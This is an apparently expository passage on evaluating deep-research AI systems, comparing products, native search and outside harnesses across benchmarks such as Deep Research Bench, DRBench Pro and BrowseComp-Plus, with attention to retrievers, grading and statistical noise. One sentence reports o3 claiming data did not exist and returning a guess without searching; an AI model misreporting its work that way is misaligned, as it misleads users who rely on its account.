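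This is the average variance of a single attempt. Two attempts will have different outcomes on about twice that fraction of prompts, or nearly 15%. Over 900 prompts, the standard error from rerunning alone is $\sqrt{0.0733/900}$, or 0.9 points. For the difference between two equally variable systems, it is about 1.3 points, so a gap of less than roughly 2.5 points could come from rerunning alone.

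Google's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5 Pro in fully correct answers is well inside that range. The 2.9-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is barely outside it, and the choice of prompts adds uncertainty. The 9.5-point gap between Google's product and its counterpart is well outside the range.

The agent failed all eight attempts on about 14% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 67% chance of success, eight attempts would solve practically all of them, so on the prompts it never solved, the agent probably lacked something that more attempts wouldn't provide, such as a way to read a particular source.

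### LiveDRBench

In 2025, Java and colleagues built LiveDRBench, a smaller benchmark based on their definition of deep research, given above. It has 100 tasks in eight categories, including finding a material from its measured properties, finding earlier work that anticipates a research idea, and listing films that meet several conditions. Many tasks reverse an existing exercise. For example, the system gets a list of datasets and has to find the paper that uses them, rather than reading the paper and listing its datasets.

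The league table lists Google's product beside Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it ran on. Here the researchers did report the settings. They typed the tasks into the products' chat windows by hand and answered any clarifying question with something like "Go Ahead". They ran the reasoning models through APIs with web search turned on. The scores below are F1 averages that weight every task equally. Those for the three models are calculated from the published category scores.

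| System | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Product | 0.55 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Product | 0.33 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Product | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Model | 0.18 |
| o4-mini with search | Model | 0.17 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | Model | 0.07 |

All three products rank above all three models, but Java and colleagues chose reasoning settings that gave each model about 30 seconds of thinking. OpenAI's product took between 5 and 30 minutes, by OpenAI's own estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the models struggled under this limit and treat that as a sign of how hard the tasks are, but it is at least as much a sign that the models had too little time.

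Given that handicap, Google's Gemini product led its own model by a surprisingly small margin of 0.05. The product did much better at listing films and other entities (0.34 against 0.15), where a system has to check 80 to 140 candidates and extra time helps, but much worse on prior research (0.08 against 0.31). The smaller o4-mini, in its 30 seconds, beat Google's product in four of the eight categories. OpenAI's product had a much larger lead, but the most closely related model, the general o3, was not tested.

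The marking may have helped the products too. When a system gave a correct answer that was missing from the reference list, Java and colleagues added it. They say they did this for "all DR systems under evaluation", which may or may not include the reasoning models. If it doesn't, a correct answer missing from the original list would have counted for a product but against a reasoning model.

At a conference in 2026, Java and colleagues reported the share of necessary searches each system made, defining these as the smallest set of queries that would uncover the required information. OpenAI's product covered 66.0% of them, Perplexity's 52.0% and Google's 46.8%. DeepResearcher, an open-source system running a 32-billion-parameter model, covered 53.4% with about ten queries per task, compared with about 63 for Google's product.

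Java and colleagues conclude that search breadth is the bottleneck. The results for OpenAI's product support this, since it made the most independent queries and had the highest F1. The results for the other systems fit less well. Google's product made six times as many queries as DeepResearcher but missed more of the necessary ones, so many of its searches must have been for things the answer didn't require.

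## One model run as a product, with native search and in an outside harness

The same model can rank very differently with native search than in an outside harness. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max twice among 16 systems. It came fourth in the researchers' own harness and thirteenth with native search.

Comparing a model with itself is more informative than an ordinary ranking because it holds the model fixed. Apart from chance, any difference in score has to come from the software around the model or the grading. If changing that software can move one model's score by 11 points, a five-point gap between two models tested with different software is weak evidence about the models.

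Two systems with the same model name may not have the same weights, as with OpenAI's deep research and the general o3. Products also offer several models or versions, so an evaluator has to check which one is running. *ReportBench* (2025) tests products alongside models that have an outside search engine and page reader. The researchers made sure that OpenAI's product was the standard version on o3, and they switched on both "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and "Deep Research" in Google's interface. Even when the weights are identical, two arrangements usually differ in several other ways at once, so a gap in performance reflects the combined effect of those differences and can't be attributed to any one of them.

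### FutureSearch's test of May 2025

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is an early and detailed comparison from FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents. The benchmark had 89 tasks in eight categories, with answers that people had worked out carefully. One task is to find the highest reported score on Cybench, a benchmark for AI agents. Another is to work out how many months passed between the release of Google's PaLM 540B and the release of the first downloadable model to beat it on a standard knowledge test. Other tasks are to list major US data centres for AI, find the original source of a claim, or estimate the probability that Tesla announced a hydrogen car.

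Scores run from 0 to 1. Depending on the category, they measure whether an answer is right, how much of a list it covers, or how close the probability it gives is to a human analyst's. Bosse and colleagues guess that a perfect agent would score about 0.8, because some tasks are subjective and the grading contains errors.

The original study ran 12 models, counting two of them both with and without thinking, twice per task in the same ReAct loop, with a Google search tool and a tool for reading pages. According to *DeepResearchBench*, Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, a model may take at most 50 actions per attempt, is told to be as comprehensive as possible, and chooses from a list of helpful tips. The cap probably made little difference in the original study, because runs averaged 5 to 15 rounds of the loop.

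Each model ran on both the live web and RetroSearch, FutureSearch's stored copy of part of the web. Before the test, a crawler searches each topic widely and saves the pages it finds. When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch runs it on a live Google search service, drops every result without a stored copy, writes new snippets with a small language model, and returns the list in Google's format. The agent therefore reads old pages in the order today's search engine ranks them. Bosse and colleagues assume that this leaks little information, but they had not yet tested that assumption.

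| Model in the ReAct loop | Live web | Stored pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
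| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

With the same model in the same loop, scores were 0.03 lower on average with stored pages than on the live web. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, the drop was as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on the live web. Some of the difference is chance, since two runs of the same agent can choose different queries, but the crawler may also have missed pages that the tasks needed.

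### The eleven commercial tools

Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial products to RetroSearch, so people typed the tasks into the products' websites, and the products searched the live web. The researchers tested 11 tools, once per task, on 66 of the tasks. The other 23 require blocking a web page that contains the answer, which outside testers cannot do in a commercial product.

The products got the same prompts as the loop. When OpenAI's deep research asked a clarifying question, the testers replied "You decide", and they accepted Google's research plan unchanged. They then used a second prompt to have each product put its answer into a fixed format. This step caused some errors, which the testers tried to correct by hand. For example, one product found 19 links but returned only 17.

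The paper describes the products' results in words and charts rather than in a table of scores. ChatGPT with o3 and web search came first, ahead of both OpenAI's deep research and o3 in the ReAct loop. In a follow-up post, FutureSearch (2025) called the lead over deep research "quite noticeable", even though deep research ran for much longer. Perplexity's ordinary Pro search also beat its Deep Research. By contrast, Gemini Deep Research was clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Claude Research was very slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 with search, a difference FutureSearch attributed to noise. Claude 3.7 did better in the ReAct loop than in either of those products.

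The contrast between o3 and Claude is the most useful result. In the loop, they scored 0.51 and 0.49 on the live web, but as products, ChatGPT ranked first and the Claude products ranked near the middle. Most of that difference apparently came from what OpenAI and Anthropic had built around their models, so a reader who compared only the products would overestimate o3's advantage as a research model.

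As far as the testers could tell, Anthropic's products couldn't read PDFs, which some tasks required. That would explain at least part of the gap for Claude. FutureSearch also inferred that Anthropic had probably put little effort into its chat interface, but the lack of PDF support alone might account for much of the gap.

The o3 result is harder to explain. ChatGPT with o3 often checked its answers before finishing, while o3 in the loop tended to stop early. In one case o3 reported that the data didn't exist and returned a guess without searching. Bosse and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's hidden instructions encouraged thoroughness, and that OpenAI had probably trained o3 to use OpenAI's own search tool. They ran o3 in the loop at its default "medium" reasoning effort and describe their prompting as a light attempt to draw out the models' abilities. A more demanding prompt might have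 narrowed the gap.

An ambiguous line in the protocol makes ChatGPT's lead a little less certain. ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to choose, and the testers say they "always picked the right one". This could mean the answer on the right-hand side, which would not have favored ChatGPT, or the correct answer, which would have given ChatGPT two attempts at some tasks.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's special training for deep research had limited benefit on tasks with simple success criteria. That is reasonable, but the finished o3 in ChatGPT may have been better than the early version used for deep research. Deep research also writes long reports, which earned no credit in this test.

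### Single runs and two webs

A single run on 66 tasks is a small sample. Suppose that the difference between two systems' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when many tasks are marked simply right or wrong. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{66}}\approx 0.05$$

and a gap below about 0.1 could be chance. The authors themselves say they are not confident that ChatGPT's lead over o3 in the loop would hold in a larger sample. The smaller contrasts, such as the one between Anthropic's two products, deserve even less weight.

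It is also unclear whether the loop's scores in the combined comparison came from live or stored pages. They probably came from live pages, since the paper describes its main results as live. If they came from stored pages, the products had the advantage of live access, which raised o3's score by 0.05 in the table above.

The claim-checking tasks barely test search. Models with no tools averaged 0.61 on them, compared with 0.62 for the loop on the live web. Better search could hardly raise the products' scores there, so including these tasks pulls the averages closer together.

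FutureSearch has since enlarged the benchmark to 169 tasks, each with 10,000 to 100,000 stored pages. Its leaderboard, last updated on 10 June 2026, lists only models in FutureSearch's own harness, so it no longer compares a model with its product. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 33 points on F1 in Google's DeepSearchQA table, but on this leaderboard it scores 0.548 at high effort, against 0.481 for GPT-5. The tasks differ, but this is further evidence that Claude's low score in Google's table reflected a poor setup more than a poor model.

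### How DRBench Pro builds and scores its tasks

Huang and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Tencent, grade research reports on how much relevant knowledge they cover. They start with 48 Wikipedia articles, two from each of 24 subject areas, on topics such as the roguelike video game genre and the Cunard shipping line. A program follows links up to three steps from each article, and Claude Opus 4.8 picks which links to keep, producing a tree of about 1,500 topics for each article. Claude then selects three groups of ten branches from each tree, for a total of 144 cases.

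For each case, Claude writes a research question about the broad theme, without listing the hidden topics. It also turns every link in the tree into a rubric, a yes-or-no requirement for the report. In the roguelike case, one rubric requires the report to state that Ken Arnold wrote the first curses library, the software used to draw games like *Rogue* on text screens. There are 44,102 rubrics, or about 306 per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the report meets each one, and a partly met rubric counts as unmet.

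The scores depend on where in the tree the met rubrics are. Let $x(v)$ be 1 if the report meets the rubric that leads to topic $v$, and 0 otherwise. A topic at the end of a branch scores $x(v)$ for both breadth and depth. For any other topic,

$$B(v)=0.6\,x(v)+0.4\,\overline{B}$$

$$D(v)=0.25\,x(v)+0.75\,d\,\big[0.75+0.25\,x(v)\big]$$

Here $\overline{B}$ is the average breadth of the topics directly below $v$, and $d$ is a weighted average of their depth scores, ranked from highest to lowest, with each score counting half as much as the one before. The bracket reduces the credit for deeper topics when the report misses the link that leads to them.

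A report's breadth is the plain average over its ten branches, and its depth uses the same weighted average as $d$. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{BD}$. The ten links directly out of the starting article therefore count heavily. If every branch continues past its first topic, a report that meets those ten rubrics and none of the other 296 or so gets 0.60 for breadth, 0.25 for depth and $\sqrt{0.60\times0.25}$, or about 39%, overall.

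### Sixteen systems in three groups

Huang and colleagues sort their 16 entries into deep-research products, models with native search, and models run in the researchers' own harness. The harness gives every model the same workflow and budget, and two tools, one to search and one to open pages. Both work on a stored copy of the English Wikipedia from July 2026. The scores below are percentages, and the last column is the average report length.

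| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep-research products** | | | | |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 |
| **Models with native search** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
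| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 |
| **Models in the researchers' harness** | | | | |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 |
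| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 |

The deep-research products have no general advantage here. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, both with native search, beat all three, although o3 Deep Research is much older than either model. Perplexity's deep-research product leads its Sonar Reasoning Pro by only 1.3 points overall. The deep-research reports are almost three times as long, and they score higher on depth but slightly lower on breadth.

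Huang and colleagues first built 720 cases and tested the three products on all of them. In random samples of 144 of these cases, a product's score was within two points of its score on the full set about 97% of the time. Perplexity's 1.3-point gap is therefore too small to rely on, while a gap of ten points or more is very unlikely to come from the choice of cases.

### The Qwen example

Qwen appears in all three groups. Qwen Deep Research scored 35.16, Qwen3.8 Max with native search scored 36.53, and Qwen3.8 Max in the researchers' harness scored 47.94. The first two scores are close, but the product may not run on Qwen3.8 Max. The two Qwen3.8 Max scores are the more important comparison, and they differ by 11.4 points.

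These results don't show that the researchers built a better harness than Alibaba did, because the rubrics come from Wikipedia and the researchers' harness searches only Wikipedia. A model in this harness can't spend time on news sites, shops or forums, and the pages it opens are the ones the rubrics came from, or slightly different versions of them. A model with native search can find Wikipedia too, but it has the rest of the web to choose from and may well use a museum's history of Cunard instead. A report based on the museum's page could be just as good and still meet fewer rubrics.

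Qwen3.8 Max gained 15.5 points on breadth in the harness but only 6.3 on depth, which supports this explanation. Breadth depends heavily on the ten links out of the starting article, and a model that opens that article will probably see the sentences on which the rubrics for those ten links are based.

The other models show the same pattern. On average, depth exceeds breadth by 10 points among the nine products and native-search entries, but by less than 4 among the seven entries in the Wikipedia harness. The pattern looks like an effect of the harness and its documents rather than anything peculiar to Qwen.

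A supplementary test on 24 cases gives some confirmation. Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in Open Deep Research, LangChain's free harness, with search on the open web. The model scored 52.0 on breadth and 63.3 on depth, whereas in their own Wikipedia harness it had scored 45.5 and 46.5. With the open web, its depth score was well above its breadth score, as in the products.

The same test shows that the score doesn't depend on Wikipedia alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 57.11 overall in LangChain's harness and 45.43 in the researchers' harness, while o3 Deep Research scored 52.15 on the same cases. However, in LangChain's harness DeepSeek made about 134 searches per case instead of 10 and wrote 7,130 words instead of 1,437. The extra searching and writing may account for most of the gain.

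The Qwen result shows that changing a model's harness and search sources can change its score on this benchmark by 11 points, but it leaves open whether the researchers' harness would help a user who searches the open web. Two more runs of Qwen3.8 Max would largely settle that question: one in the researchers' harness with access to the whole web, and one with native search restricted to Wikipedia, if Alibaba's search tool allows it.

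### Report length and the model that built the test

Longer reports have more room to meet rubrics, so Huang and colleagues tested how much length affected the scores. They reran the seven models in their harness on 24 cases and asked for 1,200-word reports. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, and its score fell from 49.11 to 43.31. Gemma 4 31B's reports grew from an average of 643 words to 1,035, and its score rose from 32.09 to 34.01. The gap between the two narrowed from 17.0 points to 9.3, which suggests that length accounts for a good part of the difference between the strongest and weakest models in the harness.

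The top three models stayed the same, but GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max. GLM 5.2 also exceeded the word limit by more than any other model, at nearly 1,500 words, so its one-point lead may not mean much.

The researchers did not repeat this check for the products or for native search, so it can't correct the comparison between the three groups. This limitation matters most for Perplexity's product, which wrote nearly 9,000 words per report. It matters less for Qwen3.8 Max, because the model scored higher in the harness than with native search while writing a shorter report. Even when held to about 1,200 words, it scored higher in the harness than it did with native search, where it wrote 3,091 words, though the two scores come from different sets of cases.

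The second check concerns possible bias toward Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 built the trees, questions and rubrics, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, ranked first. A model might do well on a test written by a closely related model, because the two are likely to treat the same links and facts as important.

Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, rebuild ten of the cases from the same starting articles. They tested four native-search models on both versions, and all four scored lower on Kimi's. Claude Opus 5 stayed first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Its average rank slipped from 1.2 to 1.8, while Grok's improved from 2.5 to 1.9. With only ten cases, the order of those two is uncertain. Claude probably got some help from the way the test was built, and the researchers concede that the choice of model may play a role. The check included neither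 Qwen arrangement, and because Kimi started from the same Wikipedia articles, the check doesn't measure the advantage of searching Wikipedia.

### Results that point the other way

Models don't always score higher in an outside harness. Huang and colleagues compile earlier results that include coverage scores from LiveResearchBench, another benchmark of graded reports. GPT-5 scored 83.4 there with native search but only 65.3 and 61.6 in two outside harnesses. The gap, about 20 points, is larger than Qwen's and in the opposite direction.

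In the same compilation, the advantage of Google's product over its model depends greatly on the test. On LiveResearchBench, Gemini Deep Research leads Gemini 2.5 Pro with native search by 2.7 points, 75.8 to 73.1. On DeepResearch Bench, a different benchmark from FutureSearch's similarly named one, the product leads by 14.5 points on comprehensiveness, 48.5 to 34.1. The scales differ, so the two leads are not directly comparable, and neither can be treated as the single value of Google's harness.

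OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5 to work with its own search tool, as Bosse and colleagues suspected it had done for o3. That would help explain why both models did worse in an outside harness. Alibaba may also have trained Qwen3.8 Max to use its own tools, but if so, the benefit was smaller than the advantage of the Wikipedia harness.

### Who chose the harness

Some evaluators have more reason than others to want a particular result. FutureSearch sells research agents and may have wanted its own loop to win. Its result is more credible because the loop did not win and FutureSearch advised readers to use ChatGPT with o3 instead. Huang and colleagues say they built their harness to give every model the same search service, not to raise scores. None of the 16 entries was their own model.

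In the technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun tests its own model in its own ReAct harness. The model has 196 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for each token, so it is cheap to run. On ResearchRubrics, a benchmark that grades research reports against criteria written for each task, it reportedly scored 65.3. Gemini 3.0 Pro reportedly scored 50.1 in StepFun's harness, and Google's finished product, Gemini Deep Research, scored 63.69.

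If those figures are right, StepFun's small model beat Google's large one by 15 points under what look like equal conditions. That lead is less impressive given that Google's product came within two points of StepFun's model, so a Gemini model can evidently write reports of about that standard in Google's harness. The 50.1 measures Gemini 3.0 Pro in StepFun's harness, and the model may do much better in another.

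StepFun's own model did very well in the harness, so the harness isn't simply bad, but it may suit that model unusually well. StepFun prepared training data for search and research agents, and a developer would normally produce such data with tools and instructions close to those it later tests with. Google had no chance to prepare Gemini for StepFun's harness. A reader can't tell how much of the 15-point lead comes from a better fit without a run of StepFun's model in a harness that neither company built.

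The 13.6-point gap between the two Gemini entries doesn't isolate the effect of Google's harness either, because the product's weights may differ from Gemini 3.0 Pro's. Huang and colleagues also note that the benchmark's creators acknowledge a possible bias towards longer reports, so StepFun's writing instructions could have affected Gemini's score as much as its search tools did.

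## Experiments that fix or change the search tool

The two runs of Qwen3.8 Max differed in both harness and documents. Two experimental designs separate these influences better. An evaluator can compare several models using the same frozen corpus and search tool, or keep one model in one harness and change only the search tool to measure how it affects the results.

Both designs depend on the retriever, the program that ranks the available documents for a query. BM25, a method from the 1990s, ranks a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can find a page that expresses the same idea in different words.

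### Building BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues built a frozen corpus for BrowseComp's 1,266 questions to avoid the drawbacks of the live web. The questions come with answers but no sources. One asks for a publication from before June 2023 with three authors, one of whom had been an assistant professor in West Bengal. To answer it, an agent may need the publication and a separate page about each author.

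The researchers gave o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because at least one page failed to download, sometimes because o3 had invented the address.

Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage supporting each clue and judged whether the pages together would let a person answer the whole question. If not, they searched for other pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. Each has an average of 6.1 supporting pages, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

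A corpus of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran these on Google, and collected up to 100 results for each. This added an average of 76 misleading pages per question, which resemble the supporting pages but don't support the answer. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to find the pages itself with BM25, it scored 14.6%. Most of its wrong answers on this benchmark therefore came from not finding the evidence.

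### GPT-5 and o3 with a weak and a strong retriever

Every model had a search tool that returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens. All the models used the same prompt except Search-R1, an open agent, which used the prompt it was trained with. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of searches per question. The weak retriever is BM25 and the strong one is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

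| Model | No search | Weak retriever | Searches | Strong retriever | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
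| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 7.4 | 28.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

GPT-5 leads o3 by 6.6 points with either retriever. Switching from the weak retriever to the strong one adds 14.2 points to each model, more than twice the gap between them. An evaluator who gave o3 the strong retriever and GPT-5 the weak one would find o3 ahead by 7.6 points and might conclude it was the better model. A comparison between two companies' products can mislead in the same way, because each product uses its own search tool.

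GPT-5 and o3 gained equally from switching from BM25 to the strong retriever, but other models' gains differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but loses to it by 8.1 points with the strong retriever. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap on 830 questions. Giving both models the same search tool therefore doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the least of the commercial models, which may be why the better retriever helped it less.

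With a frozen corpus and labelled pages, an evaluator can also tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. With the strong retriever, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4 retrieved similar shares of the supporting pages, 53% and 51%, but gpt-oss-120B answered 43% of the questions correctly and Opus 4 only 36%. The models probably differed mostly in how well they used what they found. An evaluator can't easily separate these two abilities on the live web, where nobody has labelled the relevant pages.

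Fixing the corpus doesn't remove all of the benchmark's weaknesses. GPT-5 and o3 answered 26% and 20% of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained them on BrowseComp. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage because questions tended to be dropped if o3 couldn't find evidence for them, although the students replaced many of the pages it found.

The corpus is also easier to search than the web. It has only 100,000 documents, which are certain to include supporting pages for every question. GPT-5 scored 59.9% using Google, about ten points less than with the strong retriever. Because the corpus is plain text, tests on it also don't show differences that matter to customers, such as whether a product can read PDFs.

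Being able to read whole pages still helps. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening complete documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The main table compares models that could read only the beginning of each page, so their order might differ if they could read further.

### No retriever is best everywhere

An evaluator who wants to treat all models alike still has to choose a retriever, and the BrowseComp-Plus results suggest an embedding retriever. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test on scientific papers, gave the opposite result. It has 1,200 questions and a collection of about 200,000 papers. Half the questions ask for one particular paper, using clues such as its number of authors, a value in one of its figures and the works it cites. The other half ask for useful background reading on a topic.

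DR Tulu, an open model trained for deep research, was tested with three retrievers that each returned five papers per search. On the questions about a single paper, it found the right paper 75.8% of the time with BM25, 46.9% with the embedding retriever gte-Qwen2 and 38.7% with ReasonIR, an embedding retriever trained for queries that need reasoning. On the background questions, BM25 and gte-Qwen2 performed about equally well.

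Hu and colleagues mainly blame the queries. DR Tulu tends to write strings of keywords, which suit BM25, while embedding retrievers are trained on ordinary sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because Search-R1 writes its queries as sentences, and BM25 still beat ReasonIR with that agent, 35.0% to 12.9%. But when Chen and colleagues had earlier tested Search-R1 with the same two methods on BrowseComp-Plus, ReasonIR won, 9.4% to 3.9%.

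Since both studies used the same agent and retrievers, the reversal probably comes from differences in the documents, the questions or the indexing. The SAGE papers are about twice as long as the BrowseComp-Plus pages. Chen and colleagues also indexed only the first 4,096 tokens of each page for their main embedding retriever, but indexed the full text for BM25. Hu and colleagues point out that this helps the embedding retriever when answers appear early in the page.

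The wording of the questions may also matter. SAGE's questions often quote the exact titles of papers that the target paper cites, and BM25 can match those titles in the reference list. When Hu and colleagues removed the clues about related papers, DR Tulu's accuracy with BM25 fell by about a quarter, more than when they removed any other kind of clue.

A third study, *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026), found the same reversal with a single agent. The researchers trained the agent to return up to ten passages and leave the answer to another model, so they scored it on recall, the share of the known evidence in its final list. On BrowseComp-Plus, recall was 39.5% with BM25 and 65.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On SynthComp, the researchers' own set of synthetic English questions, recall was higher with BM25, at 66.9% compared with 54.5%.

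Even the order of results within one search can affect recall. When a language model reordered the results before the agent saw them, average recall across the seven test sets rose from 56.0% to 62.9%. Studies comparing models on a frozen corpus would benefit from reporting results with at least two retrievers, as Chen and colleagues did, because any single retriever may favor one of the models.

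### Changing only the search provider

Companies that build agents have to choose among commercial search services, which they can't compare using a frozen corpus. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, compares them by keeping the agent fixed and changing the service behind its search tool. The agent is GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at medium reasoning effort. It runs in an open-source harness called Stirrup, with one tool for searching and another for reading a page. It scores zero on a task if it doesn't submit an answer within 25 turns.

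The resulting Search Index is the unweighted average of F1 on DeepSearchQA, accuracy on 200 hard BrowseComp questions, and accuracy on 600 private factual questions from the company's own AA-Omniscience test.

At launch in August 2026, the same model scored between 65 and 75 with each of 11 search options from seven companies, and 33 with no search. Parallel's advanced search scored highest and Brave lowest. On DeepSearchQA alone, scores with the different options ranged from 62 to 81. Changing only the search therefore made a difference of up to 19 points, more than the 15-point gap between Google's product and o3 Deep Research in Google's own DeepSearchQA table.

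Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna scored an F1 of 45 on DeepSearchQA, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5's score in Google's table. The models and graders differ, but this is one more sign that Claude lacked a working search tool in Google's test.

By 27 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 18 results with search, with scores from 68 to 86. The table shows the highest and lowest, and the services that had the same scores in September's list.

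| Search service | Index | DeepSearchQA | BrowseComp | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest result | 86 | 90 | 94 | 74 |
| Perplexity, medium | 80 | 81 | 87 | 72 |
| Perplexity, high | 79 | 81 | 86 | 71 |
| Brave, LLM context | 75 | 78 | 77 | 69 |
| You.com, highlights | 74 | 77 | 77 | 69 |
| Nimble, standard | 74 | 76 | 75 | 71 |
| Firecrawl | 73 | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| TinyFish | 71 | 67 | 75 | 71 |
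| Lowest result | 68 | 69 | 71 | 65 |
| No search | 33 | 45 | 17 | 38 |

Perplexity led Artificial Analysis's September list with a score of 80, but six newer entries had passed it by late November. Gaps of a point or two probably mean little, since each service gets one attempt per task and the BrowseComp part has only 200 questions.

A service's score on the index depends partly on which pages it finds and partly on how much useful text it gives the model. Brave scored 65 in August with its ordinary web results and 75 with "LLM context", a format it offers for language models. You.com's score rose from 68 to 74 when the test used its highlighted passages.

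Better search results can also save money and tokens. At launch, Parallel's advanced search cost slightly more per task than its basic search, but the model used about 169,000 tokens per task instead of 339,000, so the total cost per task fell from 11 cents to 8.4 cents. In a test with a token limit, an agent with better search would have more tokens left to check its answer.

### OpenAI's integrated search

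The latest charts also include OpenAI's own web search, which needs separate treatment. According to Artificial Analysis's method page, this test makes a single call to GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's search tool switched on, and OpenAI's system controls when and how often to search. The Stirrup loop and the 25-turn limit don't apply, and the filter against leaked answers works differently.

OpenAI's entry is native search, so its score reflects OpenAI's loop and limits as well as its search results. The score therefore can't show whether OpenAI finds better pages than Perplexity or Brave. Without that entry, the other services' scores still span at least 15 points.

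Because the index uses only one model, it also can't show whether another model would rank the services the same way. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* tests several models with several services, and lets them read only search excerpts rather than whole pages. These were the accuracies, in percent, with up to five turns:

| Search service | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 66.5 | 65.2 |
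| Parallel | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Exa | 52.5 | 60.1 |

The two models score almost the same with Perplexity, but the OpenAI model leads by 7.6 points with Exa. The Exa result alone would greatly overstate the OpenAI model's advantage. When given 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 leads with all three search services.

OpenRouter also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's native search. At 25 turns it scored 77.8%, the same as with Exa and below the 82.4% with Perplexity. The native run covered only 99 questions, so its score could easily be several points off. Still, the result gives no sign that OpenAI's newer models need OpenAI's search to do well, which Bosse and colleagues had suspected was true of o3.

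### Moving released agents to a new search environment

GPT-5 and Claude are general models that can work with almost any search tool. An agent trained for research may be harder to move to a new search tool, because its developer trained it with a particular tool and loop. Tsymboi and colleagues tried moving six openly released agents, including Search-R1 and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and WebSailor. They connected all six to the same corpora and retriever, and capped the text of each search result at 512 tokens.

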